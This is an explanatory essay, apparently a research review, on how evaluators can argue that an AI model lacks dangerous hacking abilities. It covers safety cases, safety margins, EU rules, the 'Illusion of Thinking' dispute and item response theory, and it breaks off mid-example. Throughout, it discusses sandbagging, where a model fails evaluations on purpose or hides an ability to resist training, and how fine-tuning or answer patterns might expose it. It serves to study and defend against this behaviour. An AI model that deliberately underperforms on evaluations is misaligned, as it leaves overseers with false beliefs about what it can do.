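Having two defenses against sandbagging helps a good deal. Suppose evaluators are 90% sure that a model isn't sandbagging, and think that fine-tuning would expose 70% of models that are. The chance that the model is sandbagging undetected is then 10% × 30%, or 3%. But the 70% must hold for the models that would actually sandbag, which may be unusually capable and selective. If fine-tuning exposes only 20% of those, the chance rises to 8%.

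Researchers can measure such rates on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a behaviour such as sandbagging. Redwood Research considers this the strongest kind of assurance but sees three limits. Sandbagging that arises naturally may work differently from the kind researchers put there. A model might also sandbag on the check itself, for instance by hiding an ability to resist training, and evaluators would have to elicit that ability before they could test for it. Finally, the check can show only that training recovers an ability the researchers already know about, but the worry is about abilities nobody has seen.

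### How a developer writes an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and rail industries have long used them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched one arguing that an AI model is "not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to". They split this argument into separate claims that the model has not crossed particular red lines.

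A month later, Goemans and colleagues developed a fuller template for arguments about hacking. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evaluators can support each with evidence. It also records "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

The template begins with a threat, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks. The method is to find and exploit software weaknesses, and the target is critical infrastructure such as the power supply. The developer has to show that the model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The highest level of attacker is a state that spends up to $1 billion and several years on an operation.

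The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. To decide which score would be dangerous, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues recommend experiments with people, but warn that volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues defined elicitation as adequate if it doesn't fall short of what the attacker in question could foreseeably manage. This is the second view. The evaluators' claim covers only the best elicitation that a data analyst with $1,000 is likely to achieve, not the best possible. Goemans and colleagues addressed sandbagging in a separate claim, with fine-tuning as the main evidence against it. They called sandbagging hypothetical and thought the models of the time very unlikely to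 be capable of it.

To keep the work manageable, the template tests the easiest threats. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be of high concern for other threats. That inference seems hasty, because a model that can't guide a beginner through a whole attack might still save an expert weeks on one difficult step, which the beginner's failure would not reveal. A developer who also worries about experts has to test separately how much the model helps them.

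Evaluators also can't write proxy tasks for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and on an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

### Setting a safety margin

Goemans and colleagues recognise that some attackers will find better prompts or tools than the evaluators did and keep them secret. They propose a conservative threshold, with the developer acting at a score well below the dangerous one so that a moderate improvement in the real world doesn't make the model dangerous. They don't suggest a figure, but an example with invented numbers shows how a developer might choose one.

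Suppose apprentices working alone solve 40% of a large pool of hacking tasks, and the developer treats that as the dangerous level. Evaluators draw 100 tasks from the pool at random, and the model solves 12 with prompts and tools that a non-expert could put together.

The model may have scored low on this sample by chance, so the evaluators first allow for that. With 12 successes in 100, they can be 95% confident that the model's success rate over the whole pool is below about 19%.

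The evaluators then allow for better elicitation by rerunning five earlier models that went through the same procedure, each with the best tools available a year after its original test. The largest gain was from 20 tasks to 35, a factor of 1.75. If the new model's score rises by the same factor, it goes from 19% to about 33%, which is still below 40%.

How much room this leaves depends on how long the bound has to last. If elicitation keeps improving at the same rate, the results are:

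| Time the bound must last | Factor | Projected upper limit | Below 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.32 | 25% | Yes |
| One year | 1.75 | 33% | Yes |
| Two years | 3.06 | 58% | No |

A developer can therefore use the same score to justify releasing a model that it will retest within a year, but not a model for which the estimated limit on its capabilities has to hold for two years.

The developer can also work backwards from the dangerous level to a threshold for acting. For a one-year bound, the upper limit on the present success rate must stay below 40% ÷ 1.75, or about 22.9%. With 100 tasks, this allows at most 15 successes, so the developer should act at 16, even though the dangerous level is 40.

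The factor of 1.75 is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from five models, and the next improvement may be a sudden jump. A fixed factor also can't hold indefinitely, since no success rate can exceed 100%. The margin assumes that the new model performed as well as it could. If it could have solved 70 tasks but deliberately solved only 12, a factor measured on models that weren't sandbagging won't cover the difference. The developer has to address sandbagging separately, using the chain of claims above.

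### What the rules require and developers report

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code that describes one way to meet these duties. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained". The word "likely" makes this definition closer to the second view than to a search for the model's absolute limit.

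Companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers and the tools the model will have in its expected use. These two minimums roughly correspond to the two kinds of bounding, although giving a model realistic tools doesn't ensure that it tries.

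The Code also covers practical causes of false failures. Evaluators should have the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. For most risks, the Code lists at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for an evaluation.

Signatories must use safety margins. According to the Code's main text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, a margin must account for possible under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The example above uses past accuracy this way. But the Code doesn't specify a number, and developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

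Under the Code, developers normally have to divide each major risk into tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. So almost every assessment contains a claim that the model cannot do something. The developer must also report the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. METR's judgement about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was conditional in much the same way, since it covered about the next six months and depended on trends continuing.

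Barnett and Thiergart proposed that outside experts review the assumptions behind an evaluation, and that development stop if the developer can't justify them. The Code calls for justifications and usually for outside evaluators too, but lets the developer decide whether to proceed.

The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after the powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

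Developers had begun to publish some of the relevant details earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation that eight developers reported with what the Code requires. The practices it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests and, in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Such details make a failure easier to interpret, but a list of methods doesn't show whether further effort had stopped raising the scores, which a reader needs to know to judge whether the margin is wide enough.

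### When attackers' methods improve

The most serious objection to a bound of this kind is that it goes out of date. Attackers keep getting better tools and prompts after the evaluators have finished, so the model's performance can rise even if its weights don't change. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't assemble a red team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

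Proponents of this view mainly reply that evaluators can treat the deployment as fixed for a short period, bound the risk for that period, and retest when methods have improved. The red team doesn't have to be more inventive than everyone else, because it can read the same published research as the attackers. If a retest shows that the model has become dangerous, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it.

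The Code has a similar arrangement. The Future of Life Institute's edition lists events that should prompt a new assessment, including new tools, more computation per answer and better evaluation methods. Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip the report if the model's capabilities have not changed, but this is hard to know without testing the model again.

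Retesting protects people only if the developer learns of a new method before attackers do much damage with it. Attackers who keep their methods private may stay ahead of the developer for months. Goemans and colleagues add that harm may come faster than monitoring can catch it, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a product. A promise to retest is therefore worth more if the developer has said in advance which result would lead it to withdraw the product.

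The arrangement also depends on keeping the weights secure. If someone steals them, the developer can no longer control who uses the model or what tools they use with it, and the bound has to cover everything the thief might try for as long as the weights are useful.

A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on a one-year bound, because people will still have copies in the second year. In the example above, the score of 12 would not justify publication if the model had to stay below the dangerous level for two years. The developer could choose a much wider margin, based on a forecast of how far elicitation will improve. It could also offer the model only through its own servers at first, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard, and use that time to see how much capability other people can elicit. If a retest after publication goes badly, the developer can warn defenders and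 use the result in planning its next release, but it can't recall the copies.

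## The view that a failure counts only if the model tried under fair conditions

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. Tired people garble sentences in languages they know well, so one garbled sentence doesn't show that a speaker's grammar is faulty.

Psychologists make the same distinction when they test children and animals. A three-year-old who fails a counting test may be unable to count, or may have misunderstood the question. Understanding the question is an auxiliary demand, something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

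*Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines. People and machines work under different constraints, so a gap between their scores may come from those constraints rather than a difference in competence. *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) warned against assuming that a language model's failure always shows a lack of competence. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is grammatical may answer wrongly only because it has trouble talking about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives the two sentences avoids this demand.

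On the third view, capturing zero of 50 flags is evidence of inability only if the model tried to capture them and nothing unrelated to hacking hindered it.

A model may also fail to use knowledge it has. Some models answer questions about what another player believes but ignore those beliefs when playing a game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible explanations: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the beliefs internally but they don't influence its actions. Prompts that get the model to reason about other people improve its results, which supports the second explanation. To test the third, researchers would need to change the represented beliefs during a game and see whether the model plays differently.

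### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the most detailed version of this view in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* In short, they argue that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried".

To apply this to hacking, an evaluator first needs an operationalisation construct, which defines what counts as hacking in the test. The construct generates queries, each with a condition for success. For example, a query might be one vulnerable program, and success would be reading out the flag. The evaluator can present the same program to the model in many ways, so one query can correspond to many inputs.

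The background conditions include the prompt that presents the task, the tools, the procedure for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities, and even the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. Harding and Sharadin take the model to be only the core mathematical function, which turns a list of these units into a score for each possible next one. They regard this boundary as largely a matter of convention. If a piece of software stays the same in every evaluation, one may as well count it as part of the model, and a very elaborate scaffold may amount to a new model. The claim that a set of weights can hack is therefore about a different thing from the claim that an agent can hack.

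In these terms, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, across queries, it reliably succeeds at X when aiming at X best explains its output.

The "if" in the definition excludes some successes as well as some failures. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. The same is true of an answer the model memorised from its training data.

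Fair conditions can differ from model to model. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) describes two people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, one only while listening to heavy metal and the other only while listening to classical music. Testing both with the same music would be unfair to at least one of them. Harding and Sharadin likewise want evaluators to look for the conditions that suit each model best, even if that means using a different prompt for each.

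### What "trying" means for a model

People say that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction, although asteroids don't try to do anything. Kittle uses such examples against philosophers who define all abilities in terms of trying. Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem by using a notion of trying that requires no intentions. On their account, a model tries to add if "adding these numbers" explains its output better than rival descriptions such as "repeating the number in the prompt".

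They propose a behavioural test in which the output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, but not when the change is irrelevant. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "plus" with "the sum of" should not. In a hacking task, the evaluator could swap one security flaw for another, then separately rename a few files. A model is trying to hack if it tries a different attack when the flaw changes but not when the file names do, so a model that refuses every time is not trying.

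This test can wrongly class a model as not trying. A model that does its best but can't tell the two flaws apart may use the same useless attack on both, so its output doesn't change when it should. Evaluators who discard such failures lose good evidence of inability.

The test can also count a deliberate failure as an honest one. A model that works out the right sum and then adds one will answer 58 to 23 + 34, even if the question is reworded, and 59 to 24 + 34. It passes both parts of the test for trying to add. The full definition can handle this case if the evaluator thinks of the description "adding the numbers and then one more", which predicts the answers better than "adding". Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not settle what best explains an output, and that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings.

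### What a failure then permits one to conclude

Suppose the model that captured no flags refused 20 of the 50 tasks, had its instructions cut off by a bug on 10, and made a recognisable attempt at the other 20. Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards the refusals, using a test of whether the model tried that the evaluators have registered in advance. The 10 interrupted runs need to be repeated under better background conditions, so only the 20 recognisable attempts count as failures.

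If those 20 tasks were a random sample, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the model's success rate when it tries is below 13.9%. With 50 failures the limit was 5.8%, and with five it would be 45%. The sample probably isn't random, though, because a model may refuse the tasks that matter most. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any model that tries on only a narrow range of queries.

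Reporting attempts separately is useful because models with very different success rates per attempt can get the same overall score. A model that tries 2% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its attempts scores 1.8%, and so does a model that tries 90% of the time and succeeds in 2% of its attempts. If someone finds a prompt that gets around refusals, the first model's score could rise to 90%, while the second model's score would barely change.

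Even if the model tries and fails 20 times, those failures are evidence only that it can't hack under that one set of conditions. By the definition, the model is able to hack if it would reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. The protocol has evaluators try several sets and conclude that the model is unable if none of them works. That conclusion doesn't strictly follow because, as Barnett and Thiergart pointed out, there may be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

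The conclusion is safer if it covers only a stated range of conditions. Harding and Sharadin allow for such "deployment-specific" abilities. For instance, users of a commercial chatbot can usually vary only the prompt, because the company controls everything else. The third view is therefore a useful addition to the second. Evaluators still bound what a stated amount of effort can get from the model, but they also check that the model was trying when it failed.

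### Agents that cannot try

Defining abilities by what would happen if someone tried is an old idea with a well-known problem. In 1912, G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something, in the sense that matters for free will, as long as they would do it if they chose to. Later philosophers replaced "choosing" with "trying". According to Kittle, most of them had given up on the approach by the early 1970s, largely because of an example that Keith Lehrer published in 1968.

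In Kittle's version, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy. Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy and cannot try to take a piece. If he did try, he would succeed. The definition therefore implies that he can take one, yet it seems clear that he can't.

Harding and Sharadin consider a similar model. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Suppose this training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try to write hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but one would naturally say that the training had removed the ability.

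Harding and Sharadin take a possible repair from the philosophers Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, who require that some suitable action be "practically available" to the agent. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces text that carries out the action. The perfect refuser would never produce such text, so it would lack the ability.

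Kittle thinks that repairs like this are circular. These philosophers treat trying to do something as simply acting, so "can Larry try?" is the question they set out to answer. If they had a good answer, they would no longer need the conditional. The probability version avoids this circularity because the probability of producing some text isn't itself an ability.

If evaluators know how often a model succeeds under each set of conditions, they know most of what they need for a forecast, so the conditional about what the model would do if it tried looks less necessary. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) defends a similar analysis, on which an ability consists in succeeding in a large enough share of possible situations. The conditional is still useful for safety purposes because it identifies the failures that could become successes if someone removed the refusals.

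Real models that refuse are not much like Larry. Harding and Sharadin point out that adversarial prompts get around refusals and that fine-tuning can undo them even when it has no hostile purpose. Whether fine-tuning makes a model try or teaches it something new is a separate question. A model that refuses 9,999 out of 10,000 dangerous requests will also still attempt about 100 out of a million.

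For users who can change only the prompt, a model that refused every request for hate speech would be like Larry. Someone who stole the weights would be more like a doctor who can cure Larry's aversion overnight. A safety case could therefore claim that these users can't get hate speech from the model, but not that nobody with the weights could.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which set off a long public argument about what a model's failures mean. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four kinds of puzzle and gradually made the puzzles larger.

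The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2^N − 1 moves. The table shows how quickly this grows. It also compares the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) needed to list every move, at an assumed ten per move, with the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek.

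| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | No |

Claude solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at roughly the same size even when they were given the algorithm and only had to carry out its steps. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity and that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers.

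The most prominent reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which the language model Claude Opus largely wrote. The paper argued that the test was at fault in three ways.

**Unsolvable puzzles.** In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three, the puzzle can't be solved with more than five pairs. Apple included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every failure against the models. This objection is conclusive, since even a perfect solver would have scored zero on those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them in a revised version of the paper. They replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

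That reply holds for the models they tested, but not for reasoning models in general. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, or with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

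**Output length.** Lawsen argued that the models were reaching their output limit, or cutting their answers short to avoid reaching it. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". As the table shows, the limit could explain failures at 13 disks, and Apple removed all puzzles with more than 12. It can't explain a collapse at eight, where listing the moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen corrected an earlier estimate and conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, but maintained that the models were stopping early by choice.

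Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require. A model that had merely stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. It still failed on puzzles with about eight disks or more.

Lawsen changed the form of the answer, asking several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they were testing reasoning, and compared using tools to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration by hand.

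In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the two sides chose different operationalisation constructs. Writing the program is a different ability from carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. The program is weak evidence of reasoning, because standard solutions to the Tower of Hanoi were probably in the training data. But someone who wants to know what the model can get done will care more about the program.

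The models might also have failed because they had to keep track of the disks themselves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) removed that burden by connecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated puzzle that displayed the position after every move and blocked illegal moves. The models failed at smaller sizes than before, often by looping through the same positions. The paper ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain, but the result counts against this explanation.

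The replies therefore refuted the results on unsolvable and oversized puzzles. They did not refute the finding that several reasoning models from 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps, even when given the method. It is less certain that this was a failure of reasoning.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a less dramatic explanation for errors in long, repetitive tasks. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until one of them tips it into a wrong output. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. With two such directions, it reduces to

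accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

Suppose c is the number of moves and r is, for illustration, 1 in 10,000. The model would then solve the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, 46% of the time with seven, 14% with eight and 1% with ten. On a graph this would look like a collapse, although the noise rate never changed. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

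Newer models have shown similar drops. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the puzzle, accuracy often fell by more than 50%, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They take abrupt drops as a sign that models rely on pattern matching, since they would expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. But they note that if a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of solving the puzzle is about p raised to the number of moves. That chance falls abruptly as disks are added, whatever causes the errors. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and these results may not apply to them.

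A scaffold can also change the result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built around language models, which solved the puzzle with 20 disks in more than a million moves without an error. Even if the whole system has this ability and the model alone does not, that should give little reassurance to an evaluator worried about attackers, because attackers can build scaffolds too.

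### When an excuse is legitimate

One worry about the third view is that its defenders can always find another excuse for a failure. When the output limit turned out not to explain the collapse at eight disks, Lawsen suggested that the models were responding to limits that they perceived but that did not exist. That may be true of some answers, but it is much harder to check than whether an answer fits within the token limit.

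Untested excuses can make a failure nearly useless as evidence. In the earlier example without sandbagging, a failure lowered the chance that a model can hack from 50% to 4.8%. If someone names an obstacle that had a 20% chance of blocking an able model, the failure lowers the chance that the model can hack only to 19%. With three such independent obstacles the figure is 34%, and with ten it is 47%, barely below the original 50%.

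A reasonable rule is to accept an excuse for a failure if the model succeeds once evaluators remove the alleged obstacle without supplying the ability itself. If the model still fails, the obstacle can't explain that failure. Until evaluators run this test, they should assign the excuse a probability and state what result would refute it. An excuse needs no test only when even a perfect solver would have failed, as with the unsolvable puzzles.

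Ideally, a test shows which part of a task the model got wrong. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and asks them to write out the position after each move. Evaluators can then tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

It can be hard to tell whether removing an obstacle also supplies the ability being tested. Suppose a model fails to find a security flaw in a long program, and someone blames the program's length. Showing the model only the ten lines that contain the flaw would remove that obstacle but also do most of the searching. To check, evaluators could give the same help to a weaker model that they know can't find such flaws. If the weaker model also succeeds, the help probably supplied the ability. A fairer test would split the program into short pieces and give the model every piece, without saying which one contains the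 flaw.

Sometimes evaluators can't remove the obstacle in time, or can't tell whether they have removed it, as when a model may be failing on purpose. The failure is then weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, though it doesn't show that the model has it. METR advises counting a spurious failure as a success if nobody can fix it. This rule is deliberately cautious and overstates what some models can do, but it gives developers a reason to repair a broken test before they rely on its result.

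## The view that the pattern of failures measures ability

A model that captures the 30 easiest of the 50 flags has probably reached the limit of its ability. If another model also captures 30 but misses the 20 easiest, something has probably gone wrong, and its score is a poor guide to what it can do.

Exam designers have studied such patterns for decades with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that use right and wrong answers to jointly estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of items (single questions or tasks). On the fourth view, IRT can estimate an AI model's ability from its passes and failures, with a margin of error, and therefore set an upper limit on that ability. The limit would also cover tasks the model has never attempted, if evaluators know how difficult those tasks are.

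### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that a test-taker passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance changes as ability moves away from b. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually set the average ability in some reference group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

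If a task has a discrimination of 1.5, a model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty passes 82% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 18% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.3, those figures are 57% and 43%, so a pass or failure is weak evidence of ability.

Multiple-choice tests often need a third parameter for guessing, because even a test-taker who knows nothing will get some answers right. Capturing a flag by guessing is practically impossible, so two parameters are a reasonable choice for hacking tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted several versions of the model to eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, which ruled out a simpler version in which all items discriminate equally. A guessing parameter improved the fit on only one of the eight.

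### From answers to an upper limit

Analysts first estimate the difficulties and discriminations from the answers of many test-takers. They then hold those numbers fixed and ask which ability would make a particular model's answers most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate. For the two-parameter model, it is the θ at which

Σ a(X − P) = 0,

where the sum runs over the items and X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If all items discriminate equally, this means that the expected number of passes equals the actual number. The estimate then depends only on how many items the model passed, not on which ones.

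Suppose a model passes three of five tasks, which have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and a discrimination of 1.5 each. Its estimated ability is about 0.52, where the expected number of passes is three, whether it passed the three easiest tasks or the three hardest.

To find the margin of error, analysts calculate the information each item provides about ability, a²P(1 − P). An item provides the most information when the model has an even chance of passing it, and little when the result is nearly certain in advance.

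| Difficulty | Chance of passing at ability 0.52 | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 0.05 |
| −1 | 91% | 0.19 |
| 0 | 69% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.20 |

The total is 1.42, so the standard error is one divided by the square root of 1.42, or about 0.84. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1.9.

That limit is loose, because a model with an ability of 1.9 would pass the hardest of the five tasks 46% of the time. Suppose there were ten tasks at each difficulty instead of one, and the model passed 30 of the 50. The estimate would still be 0.52, but the standard error would fall to 0.27 and the upper limit to about 0.96. A model at that limit would pass the hardest tasks only 17% of the time.

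Evaluators can use fewer tasks by choosing each one to be near the model's ability, as estimated from its results so far. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten items to estimate a model's score this way on some benchmarks of several hundred. But such a test contains few tasks that should be easy for the model, and failures on easy tasks are the most useful warning that an estimate is wrong.

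### When a model fails every task

For the model that captured no flags, the method gives no finite ability estimate to which evaluators could add a margin. The lower the model's assumed ability, the more probable 50 failures out of 50 become, so the maximum-likelihood estimate goes to minus infinity.

They can still get an upper limit on ability from the shape of the likelihood. If a model fails all five tasks in the example, they can find the ability at which it would have only a 5% chance of failing them all. That ability is about −0.9, so they can rule out higher abilities with 95% confidence.

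Evaluators can instead start from a prior, a distribution of how likely each level of ability was before the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which keeps every estimate finite. After five failures out of five, this prior gives a 95% upper limit of about −0.5. Centring the prior on 1, perhaps because the developer's earlier models did well, would raise the limit to about −0.1. Five failures are too few to show which prior is right, so evaluators should report the prior along with the limit.

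Fifty failures are more informative. If ten of the 50 hacking tasks were at each of the five difficulties, the likelihood method would give an upper limit on ability of about −2.9. A model at that limit would pass the easiest tasks 20% of the time and the hardest 0.06% of the time.

This conclusion is much stronger than counting failures on the hardest tasks would support. Ten failures on the ten hardest tasks show only that the model's success rate on such tasks is probably below 26%. The 0.06% figure also relies on the model's failures on easier tasks, and it is valid only if a model that fails easy tasks this often is that unlikely to pass hard ones.

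### What the limit takes for granted

Evaluators who trust such a limit have to assume that they have specified the dimensions of ability correctly. The formula above has only one dimension. If all the difficult tasks in a hacking test involve compiled programs, a model that is bad at those will get a low upper limit, even if it could carry out a difficult attack on a website.

A single dimension can fit safety benchmark results badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so the two scores would partly cancel out in an average.

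Evaluators also assume that a model's answers are independent once its ability is taken into account. Similar tasks can violate this assumption, and Kaur's correction for task families addresses this problem. In the extreme case, the 50 tasks are ten near-copies of each of five, and the model always gets the same result on every copy of a task. The evaluators then learn no more than they would from five tasks, and the standard error is 0.84 instead of 0.27.

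The item difficulties must come from test-takers comparable to the model, and human results may be a poor substitute. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development* (2026) compared a language model's answers to a questionnaire with a scale calibrated on people's answers. Relative to the other items, two items about malware were 1.8 units harder for the model than for people. The questionnaire collected self-reports and did not test ability, but a similar shift in a hacking test would put the upper limit on the model's ability in the wrong place.

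Calibrating on other language models avoids this problem, but there are far fewer models than people who sit exams. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items that discriminated best in one half, and checked them in the other. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, items picked with a standard fit kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination in the other half, compared with 76% when the fit used priors that discouraged extreme values.

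This matters for upper limits because an item's information rises with the square of its discrimination. If the true discrimination is 38% of the estimate, the item provides only about 14% of the information analysts expect at ability levels near the item's difficulty. The true standard error of a test made of such items would be about 2.6 times the reported one.

When no model has passed a task, the results show that it is difficult for current models but not how difficult. An IRT scale calibrated on those models therefore can't reliably predict how able a model would have to be to pass it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which all models got the same result. For a dangerous ability, the tasks that no model has passed may be the ones evaluators care about most.

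Finally, IRT assumes that the test-taker answers as usual. This assumption is false when a model refuses some tasks, runs into a bug or fails on purpose. Evaluators can partly check the assumption by looking at the pattern of answers.

### Checking the pattern with l_z

Person-fit is how well a test-taker's pattern of answers matches the pattern expected at the test-taker's estimated ability. *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices* (Drasgow, Levine and Williams, 1984; journal article 1985) introduced one of the most widely used person-fit measures, now called l_z.

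They started with the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers,

l = Σ [X log P + (1 − X) log(1 − P)].

An improbable pattern gives a low l. But l also depends on ability, so evaluators can't use the same cut-off for everyone. In a sample of people who took the verbal section of the SAT, an l of −42 was about average for those whose ability was near −1, but very low for the most able, who averaged about −30.

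To make the values comparable, Drasgow and colleagues subtracted the average that l would have at that ability, then divided by its standard deviation. The average is what remains when P replaces X in the formula, because P is the expected value of X. Subtracting it leaves

l − E(l) = Σ (X − P) log(P/(1 − P)).

Each term is the difference between the actual and expected result on one item, multiplied by the logarithm of the odds of passing it. The term is negative for a surprising failure on an easy item and for a surprising pass on a hard one. It is zero when the chance of passing is even.

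The variance of a single answer is P(1 − P), and the answers are independent given ability, so the variance of the sum is

Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [log(P/(1 − P))]².

Then l_z is the difference divided by the square root of this variance:

l_z = [l − E(l)] / √Var(l).

A value near 0 means that the pattern is about as probable as expected, and a large negative value means that it is much less probable. In the five-task example, the contributions are:

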